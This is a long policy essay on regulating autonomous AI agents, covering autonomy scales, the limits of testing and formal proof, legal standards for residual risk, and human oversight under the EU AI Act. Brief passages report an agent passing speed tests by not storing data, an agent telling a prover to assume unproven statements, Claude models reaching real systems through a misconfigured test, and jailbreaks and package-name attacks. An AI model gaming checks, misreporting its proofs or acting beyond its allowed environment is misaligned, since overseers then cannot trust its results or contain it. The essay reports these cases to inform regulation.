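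*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces a single autonomy level with separate grades from 0 to 5 for four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its skills. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser both score 3 for autonomy. A scale that measured only autonomy would therefore rate them the same, even though AlphaGo scores 1 for both efficacy and generality and Claude scores 3 for both.

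Profiles also have problems. Four dimensions with six grades each give 1,296 possible profiles, and no legislature will write duties for all of them. The categories can also leave cases out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, physical ones, and ones where the AI acts on the world only through people, so a bank transfer that software makes directly fits none of them. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* scores seven dimensions twice each and treats the resulting profile as the meaningful output, but it also calculates two averages, which are probably what a busy reader would look at.

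Some newer frameworks keep a single number but base it on more factors. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the level depends on which rights a system uses with no person involved at that moment, so the right to take actions appears only at level 4. Zheng and colleagues allow unapproved actions at their middle level only if the company can reverse them or limit the harm. Either scheme would probably place the two invoice agents at different levels. But the number then measures more than one thing. An agent could move up a level because its supervisor went home or because someone gave it a new password, and these changes call for different remedies.

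A single scale works best when everything else stays roughly constant. Cars on public roads do much the same task at similar speeds, and a crash is irreversible whichever system caused it, so a regulator that knows the domain can learn much of what it needs from how the work is divided between driver and system. Software agents vary far more. One may sort photographs while another moves a company's savings, with equally little supervision. Reavis accepts this point and suggests a matrix that combines the level of autonomy with what the agent can do. The FDA, the US medical products regulator, also has a grid with two axes.

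Regulators could therefore keep a short scale for the human role and use it for duties that concern people, such as how many supervisors a company needs, what training they must have and whether they must stay awake. Duties that limit damage fit the other dimensions better. For example, a €1,000 cap on any unchecked payment would protect the company's money whether the agent was at level 3 or level 5.

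## Whether any policy can remove all risk

A €1,000 cap on unchecked payments limits what one mistake by an invoice agent can cost, but the agent can still send €900 to a fraudster. Most rules on autonomous systems work like this, making harm rarer or smaller. A legislature could demand more, and forbid any system to run unsupervised until its risk was zero. The argument that no system could meet that demand and still do useful work has four premises:

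1. The world contains situations that nobody listed when designing the system.
2. Tests only sample the situations the system will meet.
3. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm.
4. People attack, misuse and alter systems.

Much of the difficulty in ruling out all risk comes from limits on what people can know about a system. A program might have no faults, but a regulator who can't establish that has to treat the residual risk as greater than zero.

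### Situations nobody listed

Developers check software against written requirements, which only approximate what people want, and against a model of its surroundings, which only approximates the world. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that had to speed up a simple database that returns the value a client stored under a given name. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test values came from a predictable generator, so the program kept the generator's starting number and recreated the values on demand. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what clients give it, or tested this one with unpredictable values.

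More careful writing would have prevented that failure, but people often discover what they want only when they see something go wrong. A company may realise only after an agent pays its first four-figure refund that it wants a person to approve large ones.

The best objection is that some worlds are small enough to list completely. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer can check them all. Krentsel and colleagues accept that nothing is missing in this case if the only requirement is a correct sum. Timing, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need their own requirements. Regulators use a weaker form of the same idea when they restrict a system's operational domain. A shuttle on an enclosed track encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a taxi, but someone can still climb the fence, and the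 shuttle can only take passengers to places along its track.

Designers can also cover situations without listing them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest that designers leave human behaviour open and require a system to be safe for every behaviour in a broad class. For example, a taxi's designers might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to three metres a second. This covers countless situations that nobody has described, but not a skateboarder at six metres a second. Broadening the class by raising the limit would make the taxi less useful, because almost anyone on the pavement might then be in front of it a moment later, and it would have to crawl.

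### What a clean test record shows

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

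If the invoice agent handles 3,000 old invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 500 invoices a week, that would average one bad payment every two weeks. More testing lowers this upper limit, but no finite number of tests brings it to zero.

The rule requires more testing when failures are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do so.

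A fleet with a spotless record also needs the fewest test miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed. The same hundred cars would need some 500 years to drive that far. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but would still need about 17 years to cover 11 billion. A company would probably have to carry paying passengers to afford so many cars, so the public would be taking part in the test.

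Butler and Finelli had reached a bleaker result at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is roughly the reliability that aviation aims for. Such software runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so testers would wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

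Fixing faults as they are found doesn't make the reliability target practical to reach. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. At that rate, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

One objection is that testers can count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a system safety mailing list, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal. He estimated that a million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock's figures are similar, at 1.6 million failure-free miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries. Counting crashes is a good way to detect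 a bad driver early. It provides weaker evidence about deaths, because it assumes that software crashes in much the same way as people do, and a car that rarely crashed but didn't brake when it did would look safer than it was.

Some systems are also easier to test than aircraft. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. Software that renews prescriptions would take longer to test. A company could replay years of old requests in an afternoon, but a doctor would have to decide whether each answer was right, which takes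 more than a tenth of a second.

Engineers can also combine components. Suppose a car has two detectors, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss only one pedestrian in 100 million. Testers can calculate that figure from each detector's error rate, which takes fairly little testing to measure. But if both fail in the same fog, the combined rate could be as bad as one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence at such low failure rates without the testing that the calculation was meant to avoid.

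These methods can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, which matters for any regulator willing to accept some risk. They still leave an upper bound on the risk that is above zero, and the bound holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them, which would make earlier safety records out of date.

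### Why no checker can judge every program

Testing only samples a program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what examining the code can establish instead. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as eventually printing the number 7. No single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

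*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm and concludes that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. Suppose such a harm checker existed. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first in isolation and, if the first finishes, opens the floodgates of a dam. The second program does harm exactly when the first one stops. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any program will ever stop, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all programs.

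Alfonseca and colleagues drew their conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. They assumed that such a machine could run any program, which would mean that no algorithm could always tell when to stop it. They wrote that a checker would at best have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

The theorem is correct but easy to overinterpret. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Although no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary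 programs.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, the "busy beaver" problem, now supports this reply. The problem concerns how long very simple machines can run before they stop. No general procedure solves it, and in 2021 about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case by proving, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it stops. The longest run among those that stop is 47,176,870 steps.

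The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still avoid approving anything harmful if it approves only programs it can prove harmless. It would answer "don't know" about the others and reject them, including many safe ones. The "positive error rate" can then consist entirely of false alarms. A regulator could do the same by putting the burden of proof on the provider.

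How limiting this is depends on how many useful programs the checker would reject. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any sound verification system will fail to certify some individual cases, however much computing power it has. CSER's suggestion that an AI needn't run arbitrary programs fits today's agents badly, because coding agents write and run new programs all day. Most of those programs are probably simple enough to analyse, but the agent's designer can't analyse them in advance.

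### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that particular software has particular properties. It is the most serious challenge to the claim that risk can't reach zero, because a proof covers every case within its scope instead of a sample. It also takes much less human work than it used to. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software and an automatic tool confirmed 49,280 separate statements about the code. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand.

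The programs still had faults. In one for SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers, the agent swapped the order of two items used to make encryption keys. All the proofs succeeded and the opening exchange with another computer worked, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs for this program covered only errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified the order of the items. A person also caught the agent telling the prover to assume statements that it had failed to prove.

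A proof also depends on things outside the program. Philipp's list includes the random-number source, the hardware's timing, and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions and could introduce faults. Engineers can shorten such a list. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported a verified compiler to another proof system in six weeks. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for the results of automatic solvers, so nobody had to trust the solvers. People still had to trust proof kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, and the paper concludes that they should now concentrate on the specifications.

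Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach needs a specification of which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker if the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system with a perfect proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 steps, that probability is about 90%, so the proof by itself can't exclude a chance of about 10% that the system violates the specification.

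Writing the specification is often harder still. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, where the harm depends on countless facts about the world and people disagree about what counts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests turning parts of what an AI has learned into verified code, but says this will probably work only for some skills, just as a physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

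Much of the practical work now concentrates on components that are easier to specify. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, had aimed mainly at control systems for physical equipment. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that AI was improving so fast that the agency would do better to build general verification tools, and names a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. By May 2026 the programme had narrowed its applications to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A firewall suits formal verification well because it lets some data through and blocks the rest, and engineers can state such rules exactly.

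Nobody can prove that the AI model inside the invoice agent will judge every invoice correctly. But a programmer could prove that the software connecting the agent to the bank refuses any payment above €1,000 without a person's approval, whatever the model does. The risk of an unapproved €50,000 payment through that connection would then be about as low as engineering can make it. The agent could still make fifty payments of €1,000 to the same fraudster unless someone had also specified a daily limit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that formal verification can eliminate entire classes of weakness but "cannot eliminate all risks".

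### Attack, misuse and alteration

Tests estimate how often a system fails on the inputs it normally receives, but an attacker looks for the inputs that make it fail. If one request in a billion makes the invoice agent pay a stranger, an honest supplier will almost certainly never send it, but a thief who finds it can send it every day. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT over several months before its release, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day. Attackers also exploit predictable mistakes. Coding agents often try to install software packages that don't exist, and Krentsel and colleagues note that criminals register those names in advance so that the agent installs the criminals' code.

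A policy that aims to reduce harm has to include the harm that other people cause with the system, including through crime. If a thief tricks the agent into handing over the company's money, the thief is to blame. That may well settle who should pay or go to prison, but the company has still lost its money.

Isolation is a stronger answer. Outsiders can't send malicious requests to a system with no connection to them, and verified software can protect the connections that remain. But a system assumed to be isolated may not be. Krentsel and colleagues describe tests in which Claude models were told to attack simulated targets and that they had no internet access. A partner had set up the environment wrongly, and in three of 141,006 runs the models reached the internet and got into the real systems of three organisations, treating them as part of the exercise. No one intended this, but the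 partner's mistake had changed the conditions on which the test's safety depended. The same happens to working systems whenever a customer changes a setting or adds a password.

### Whether a ban brings the risk to zero

The strongest objection to the argument is that a policy of prohibiting the system does eliminate the risk. For example, a driverless taxi can't run anyone over if nobody may operate it. The four premises don't rule this out, because they all concern systems in use.

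A ban removes the risk from the banned system if everybody obeys it. But total risk also includes the harm done by people who evade the ban, the harm done by whatever replaces the system, and the harm that the system would have prevented. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock point out that if test data wrongly suggest that driverless cars are no safer than human drivers, the resulting delay in introducing them "needlessly" prolongs the risks of human driving.

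In an invented example, two regions each need a million prescription renewals a year. One allows software to handle all of them, and it seriously harms 20 patients per million renewals, twice as many as doctors do. The other bans the software, so some patients see a doctor, some turn to an illegal online service, and some go without their medicine. The last two groups come to harm more often.

| Outcome under the ban | Harmed per million | Region with many doctors | Region with few doctors |
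|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor renews | 10 | 900,000 patients, 9 harmed | 700,000 patients, 7 harmed |
| Illegal service renews | 100 | 40,000 patients, 4 harmed | 100,000 patients, 10 harmed |
| Patient goes without | 50 | 60,000 patients, 3 harmed | 200,000 patients, 10 harmed |
| **Total with the ban** | | **16 harmed** | **27 harmed** |
| **Total without the ban** | | **20 harmed** | **20 harmed** |

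The ban prevents four serious injuries a year in the first region and causes seven in the second. The software, the doctors and the illegal service are each as dangerous in one region as in the other, so the difference comes entirely from where the patients go. If strict enforcement in the second region left the illegal service's customers without medicine, serious injuries there would fall only to 22 a year, which is still more than the 20 with legal software.

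A ban therefore works best when a safe substitute is available and evasion is difficult. A rule against unapproved payments might qualify, provided that an employee actually checks the invoice instead. A ban's effects may also change over time. A region that bans the software might train more doctors. The software might also improve until it harmed only five patients per million, and the ban would then cause harm in both regions.

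### When the harm would be catastrophic

This comparison uses expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its size. A supporter of a ban can reply that expected harm is the wrong measure when the worst outcome is catastrophic or irreversible. Suppose one machine is certain to kill ten people a year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year, but it seems reasonable to worry far more about the second.

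Part of the reason is that nobody would know the one-in-a-million figure. By the rule of three, it would take three million machine-years without a catastrophe to support it. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the expected toll would be a thousand deaths a year, yet decades would probably still pass without a catastrophe. Irreversibility matters as well. Krentsel and colleagues propose addressing gaps in requirements and models by watching systems in use, learning from what goes wrong and revising. That only works if people survive the first failure and can still change course.

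These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify every ban. With enough imagination, someone can connect almost any technology to a disaster. A ban may also increase the chance of catastrophe if it leaves development to people who ignore both the law and ordinary precautions. Anyone who proposes to ban fully autonomous agents on these grounds should describe a plausible route to the catastrophe and explain why a ban would make it less likely. Errors by software that renews prescriptions would mostly harm patients one at a time, so expected harm seems a fair guide to regulating it. An agent that controls a power grid is a better candidate for precaution.

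Regulators can limit how often harm of each size may occur, rather than combine all harms into one expected value. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such limits as a "societal risk curve". A regulator using one could allow a machine that injures a few people a year and refuse one that might kill millions, even if their expected harm were equal. Even for catastrophic harm, though, the permitted frequency has to be above zero if the system is to run at all.

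## How much remaining risk the law accepts

Legislatures and courts differ widely on how much risk to permit. Some have tried to allow none. Others weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, the benefits of the product, or the harm people cause when doing the same work. Most of these laws judge the residual risk, so a provider must first reduce the risk and then justify what remains.

### From hazard to verdict

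ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, advises people who write safety standards, and its sequence of steps is common in product law. A designer identifies the hazards in both intended use and easily foreseen misuse. The designer then removes or reduces them by changing the design, adds guards against the rest, and warns users about what remains. Design changes come first because they tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. Finally, someone decides whether the residual risk is tolerable, and if it isn't, the process starts again.

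The invoice agent's main hazard is paying a fraudster. The provider could design out much of this hazard by letting the agent pay only bank accounts that the company has used before. The €1,000 cap is a guard. The provider might also warn the company that the agent can't detect when an established supplier bills twice for the same delivery.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still hurt someone. It recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because buyers might think a "safety helmet" removes all risk. The tolerable level of risk depends on "the current values of society", which gives designers little basis for calculating it.

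The medical standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires objective criteria but specifies no acceptable levels. The manufacturer must also judge the overall residual risk, and may use different criteria for it than for individual risks. If a device has 20 hazards, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing the patient, a manufacturer might accept each one but reject the total risk of about one in 500.

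Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies much the same sequence to high-risk AI. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and inform deployers. Article 9(5) then requires that both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated text).

The provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it runs the risk management system and the sentence doesn't assign the judgement to anyone. For most uses on the high-risk list, no outside body has to agree before the system is sold, though authorities can challenge the judgement later. The provider must also set metrics and probabilistic thresholds before it tests the system, which makes it harder to call a disappointing result acceptable afterwards.

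Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes from the assessment any danger that nobody could reasonably reduce, however large. That would be a strange result for a safety law, and the duty to judge the overall residual risk suggests a broader reading.

Technical standards may settle some of this, since the law presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official EU standard. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses this presumption and the need for further guidance. But if the AI standards resemble ISO 14971, they will prescribe a procedure and let the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

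None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

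### Zero risk and significant risk

The US Congress tried to permit no risk in the Delaney clause of 1958, which bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The clause worked badly for pesticides. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes how regulators could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks on raw food, but had to apply the clause to residues that became concentrated in processed food. Grapes with a trace of a pesticide could therefore be legal while the raisins made from them were not, because drying had concentrated the residue.

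The clause could also make food more dangerous. It covered only cancer, so regulators could approve a pesticide with a larger risk of some other disease while refusing one with a tiny cancer risk. Laboratories had also learned to detect residues in parts per trillion, and a rule against any measurable amount became stricter as instruments improved. Supporters replied that the public didn't want carcinogenic pesticides in its food, no matter how small the risk.

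In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt insignificant cancer risks from the Delaney Clause, but a court ruled in 1992 that the clause's wording allowed no exemptions. In 1996 Congress moved pesticide residues out of the clause and under a new standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The responsible House committee expected the agency to read this, for cancer, as a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million.

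The Delaney clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA (2025) stated in the same announcement that the mechanism that caused the cancer does not occur in humans. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to reformulate their products. The ban does little damage, even though it looks unscientific, because companies can make sweets in other colours.

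In its 1980 benzene decision, the US Supreme Court declined to read a zero-risk rule into the law on workplace chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to one. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet, without finding that exposure at 10 parts caused leukaemia. Four of the nine justices concluded that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets a standard. A fifth rejected the limit on constitutional grounds.

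Three of those four justices also wrote, as examples, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the agency has to use its judgement for anything in between. Industry witnesses had estimated that the old benzene limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most about one worker in 2,000, which is close to the justices' example of a significant risk, so OSHA might have won if it had argued this itself.

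The case also depended on who had the burden of proof. The same three justices held that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to justify the risk of its own system. When a technology is new, neither side may have enough evidence to prove its case, and the burden of proof can then decide the outcome whatever level of risk the law sets.

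### Cost, benefit and the human alternative

Under British law, how much risk may remain depends on whether further precautions would be reasonable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a death in a mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. Risk specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

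Cases in between require judgement, and HSE has no formula for them. Its nuclear inspectors have started from a rule of thumb that a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit where it protects workers. Where it protects the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. The gross disproportion test is itself open to dispute. SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, reports that in the later case *Baker*, the senior judge Lord Mance called it an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

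The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about cost. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. The definition doesn't mention money, so it is harder for a manufacturer to refuse a safeguard just because it is expensive. A manufacturer can refuse one that would make the device worse for patients, and BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* likewise accepts that further controls may be unnecessary in that case.

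Regulators can also compare a machine with the people it replaces. The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) called for a "positive balance of risk", meaning that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission considered automated driving an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than people do. Some road laws use other tests, such as "unreasonable risk" or comparison with a competent driver.

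This standard accounts for the harm that continues while a better machine awaits approval. Its weakness is that it requires no further safety improvement once the machine is slightly better than a person, so a carmaker could meet it while leaving out a €10 part that would save hundreds of lives.

### One system under five standards

Suppose software renews prescriptions for 250,000 patients, and its mistakes seriously injure eight of them a year. Doctors doing the same work would injure ten by mistake. The software also prevents 30 other injuries a year, to patients who would run out of medicine because doctors are slower.

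The provider could connect the software to hospital records, so that it could check for new stomach ulcers before renewing a blood thinner. The link would cost €4 million a year and prevent four of the eight injuries. If the regulator values each prevented injury at €200,000, the benefit is €800,000, a fifth of the cost.

| Standard | What it considers | May the software run without the link? |
|---|---|---|
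| Zero risk | Whether it injures anyone | No, and not with the link either |
| Significant risk | One injury a year per 31,250 patients | Depends where the regulator draws the line |
| As low as reasonably practicable | €4 million against €800,000 | Yes with a factor of two, no with a factor of ten |
| As far as possible | Four fewer injuries and no loss of benefit | No |
| Better than the human alternative | Eight injuries against ten | Yes |

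The result of the significant-risk test depends on the period it covers. A risk of one in 31,250 a year becomes roughly one in 1,000 over 30 years of treatment. The justices in the benzene case gave one in 1,000 as an example of a significant risk, though they were writing about deaths. The ALARP result depends on whether HSE's inspectors would call this risk to the public low or high.

If the benefit-risk ratio is taken literally as a division, the medical test can favour a change that leaves patients as a whole worse off. Suppose the hospitals took several days to answer each request for records, and six more patients ran out of medicine as a result. The software would then prevent 24 injuries and cause four, instead of preventing 30 and causing eight. The ratio would improve from 3.75 to 6, but the net number of injuries prevented would fall from 22 to 20. Requiring the link would be a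 mistake in this case, and a sensible regulator would compare the net figures.

Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't settle which standard a provider should apply to a system like this. It accepts some residual risk, which rules out a zero-risk test. The requirement to reduce risk as far as is "technically feasible" seems to favour the hospital link, which is expensive but feasible. But Article 9 also refers to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate and to an "appropriate balance" between measures, and a provider could cite either phrase to argue that €4 million is too much.

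There is a good case for combining two of the standards. The human comparison could set the minimum for entering the market, and the gross disproportion test could then determine which further safeguards the provider must add. That would keep out software that is worse than doctors without letting a provider stop improving its software as soon as it is slightly better than they are.

### When developers set their own limits

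The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models even more discretion. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to write their own acceptance criteria for large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons.

A signatory normally defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. One tier might cover models that could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached. The signatory then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory has to reduce it before going ahead.

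A company in a commercial race has a strong reason to find its own product acceptable, and it could revise a tier when a new model comes close to reaching it. Two companies could also set different limits, so one might expose the public to a risk that the other had refused to impose. The tiers mostly describe abilities, and knowing that a model could help make a pathogen doesn't establish how likely anyone is to use it that way or how many people would die.

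In the code's defence, developers know far more about their models than any outsider, and there is no agreed figure for acceptable catastrophic risk that a regulator could impose. Written criteria are also better than none, because the Commission can read them, compare companies and ask why a company has changed a tier. Medical device manufacturers have long set their own criteria under ISO 14971.

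The medical comparison only partly supports the code. Outside bodies examine the riskier medical devices before sale, but the code has no equivalent approval step. Patients who accept a device's risk also usually receive its benefit. People killed in an AI-assisted epidemic may never have used the model, and they have no say in the developer's criteria. It therefore seems reasonable to let developers propose the criteria, but a public authority should approve them, at least for risks of mass death.

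### Who bears the remaining risk

Total injuries can fall even as injuries rise among some people. Suppose that a tenth of the patients in the prescription example, 25,000 people, have medical records scattered across several clinics. The software does badly with such records, and six of the eight injuries it causes are in this group. Doctors would have caused four injuries in the group, one through mistakes and three through delays.

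| Injuries a year | Doctors | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 patients with scattered records | 4 | 6 |
| 225,000 other patients | 36 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **8** |

The software passes the human comparison easily, but it makes the smaller group worse off. Narrowing the operational domain would fix this. If doctors kept the patients with scattered records and the software took everyone else, total injuries would fall to six and neither group would be worse off. The provider would discover the problem only if it counted injuries by group. Article 9 requires it to consider the effects on children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but the acceptability test in Article 9(5) covers hazards and the overall risk, not how the risk is distributed.

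Sometimes the people who benefit from a system cannot be separated from those it puts at risk. Driverless cars share the streets with pedestrians, so a fleet might save many passengers while hitting more people on foot. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), from the road safety organisation ETSC, reports that an expert group for the European Commission examined whether pedestrians and cyclists would face more risk. ETSC thought the group should have taken a stronger position on the safety baseline that such vehicles must meet.

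Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would accept the fleet, since refusing it would lead to more of them. The pedestrians can object that they bear an extra risk for the sake of passengers who chose to ride. ISO 14971 notes that people judge a risk differently when exposure seems involuntary or when it falls on a vulnerable group, and there are moral as well as psychological reasons for this. But a rule against ever increasing anyone's risk would block almost any change to a road, including a new crossing that brings more traffic past someone's door.

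A regulator could instead give extra weight to harm to people who neither chose the risk nor benefit from it. It could demand more expensive safeguards for pedestrians than for passengers, such as lower speeds near schools. If pedestrians still faced a much higher risk than before, the regulator would have good reason to refuse the fleet even though total risk had fallen. A very small increase in their risk seems acceptable if it saves many lives.

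## What human oversight can and cannot do

Lawmakers who accept some remaining risk often want a person to oversee the system. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it, like an employee who signs off every payment the invoice agent proposes. A person on the loop watches the system work and can step in, like an employee who sees payments go out and can halt them. A finance director might instead decide only whether and where the agent runs, for example by limiting it to existing suppliers, without reviewing individual invoices.

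Each arrangement fails differently. Payments that need a person's approval stop when that person goes home. If someone only watches the payments and can step in, they all go through while that person is away. The finance director can't catch an individual mistake, but can withdraw an agent that makes too many. People also combine these roles. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that programmers set limits for their agents beforehand, plan with them, watch them work and review the results.

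### Article 14 of the AI Act

Providers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, this oversight should prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the EU AI Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the product or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

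As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

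The list does not require a person to approve each output, so someone on the loop could apparently satisfy it. A person who only decides where the system runs probably could not satisfy it, because the fourth ability applies "in any particular situation".

The list describes what overseers must be able to do, so a provider could arguably comply without showing that anyone catches mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective". *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn about it in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets in a day. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training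 and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds little if both people make the same mistake, as they may well do with a close lookalike.

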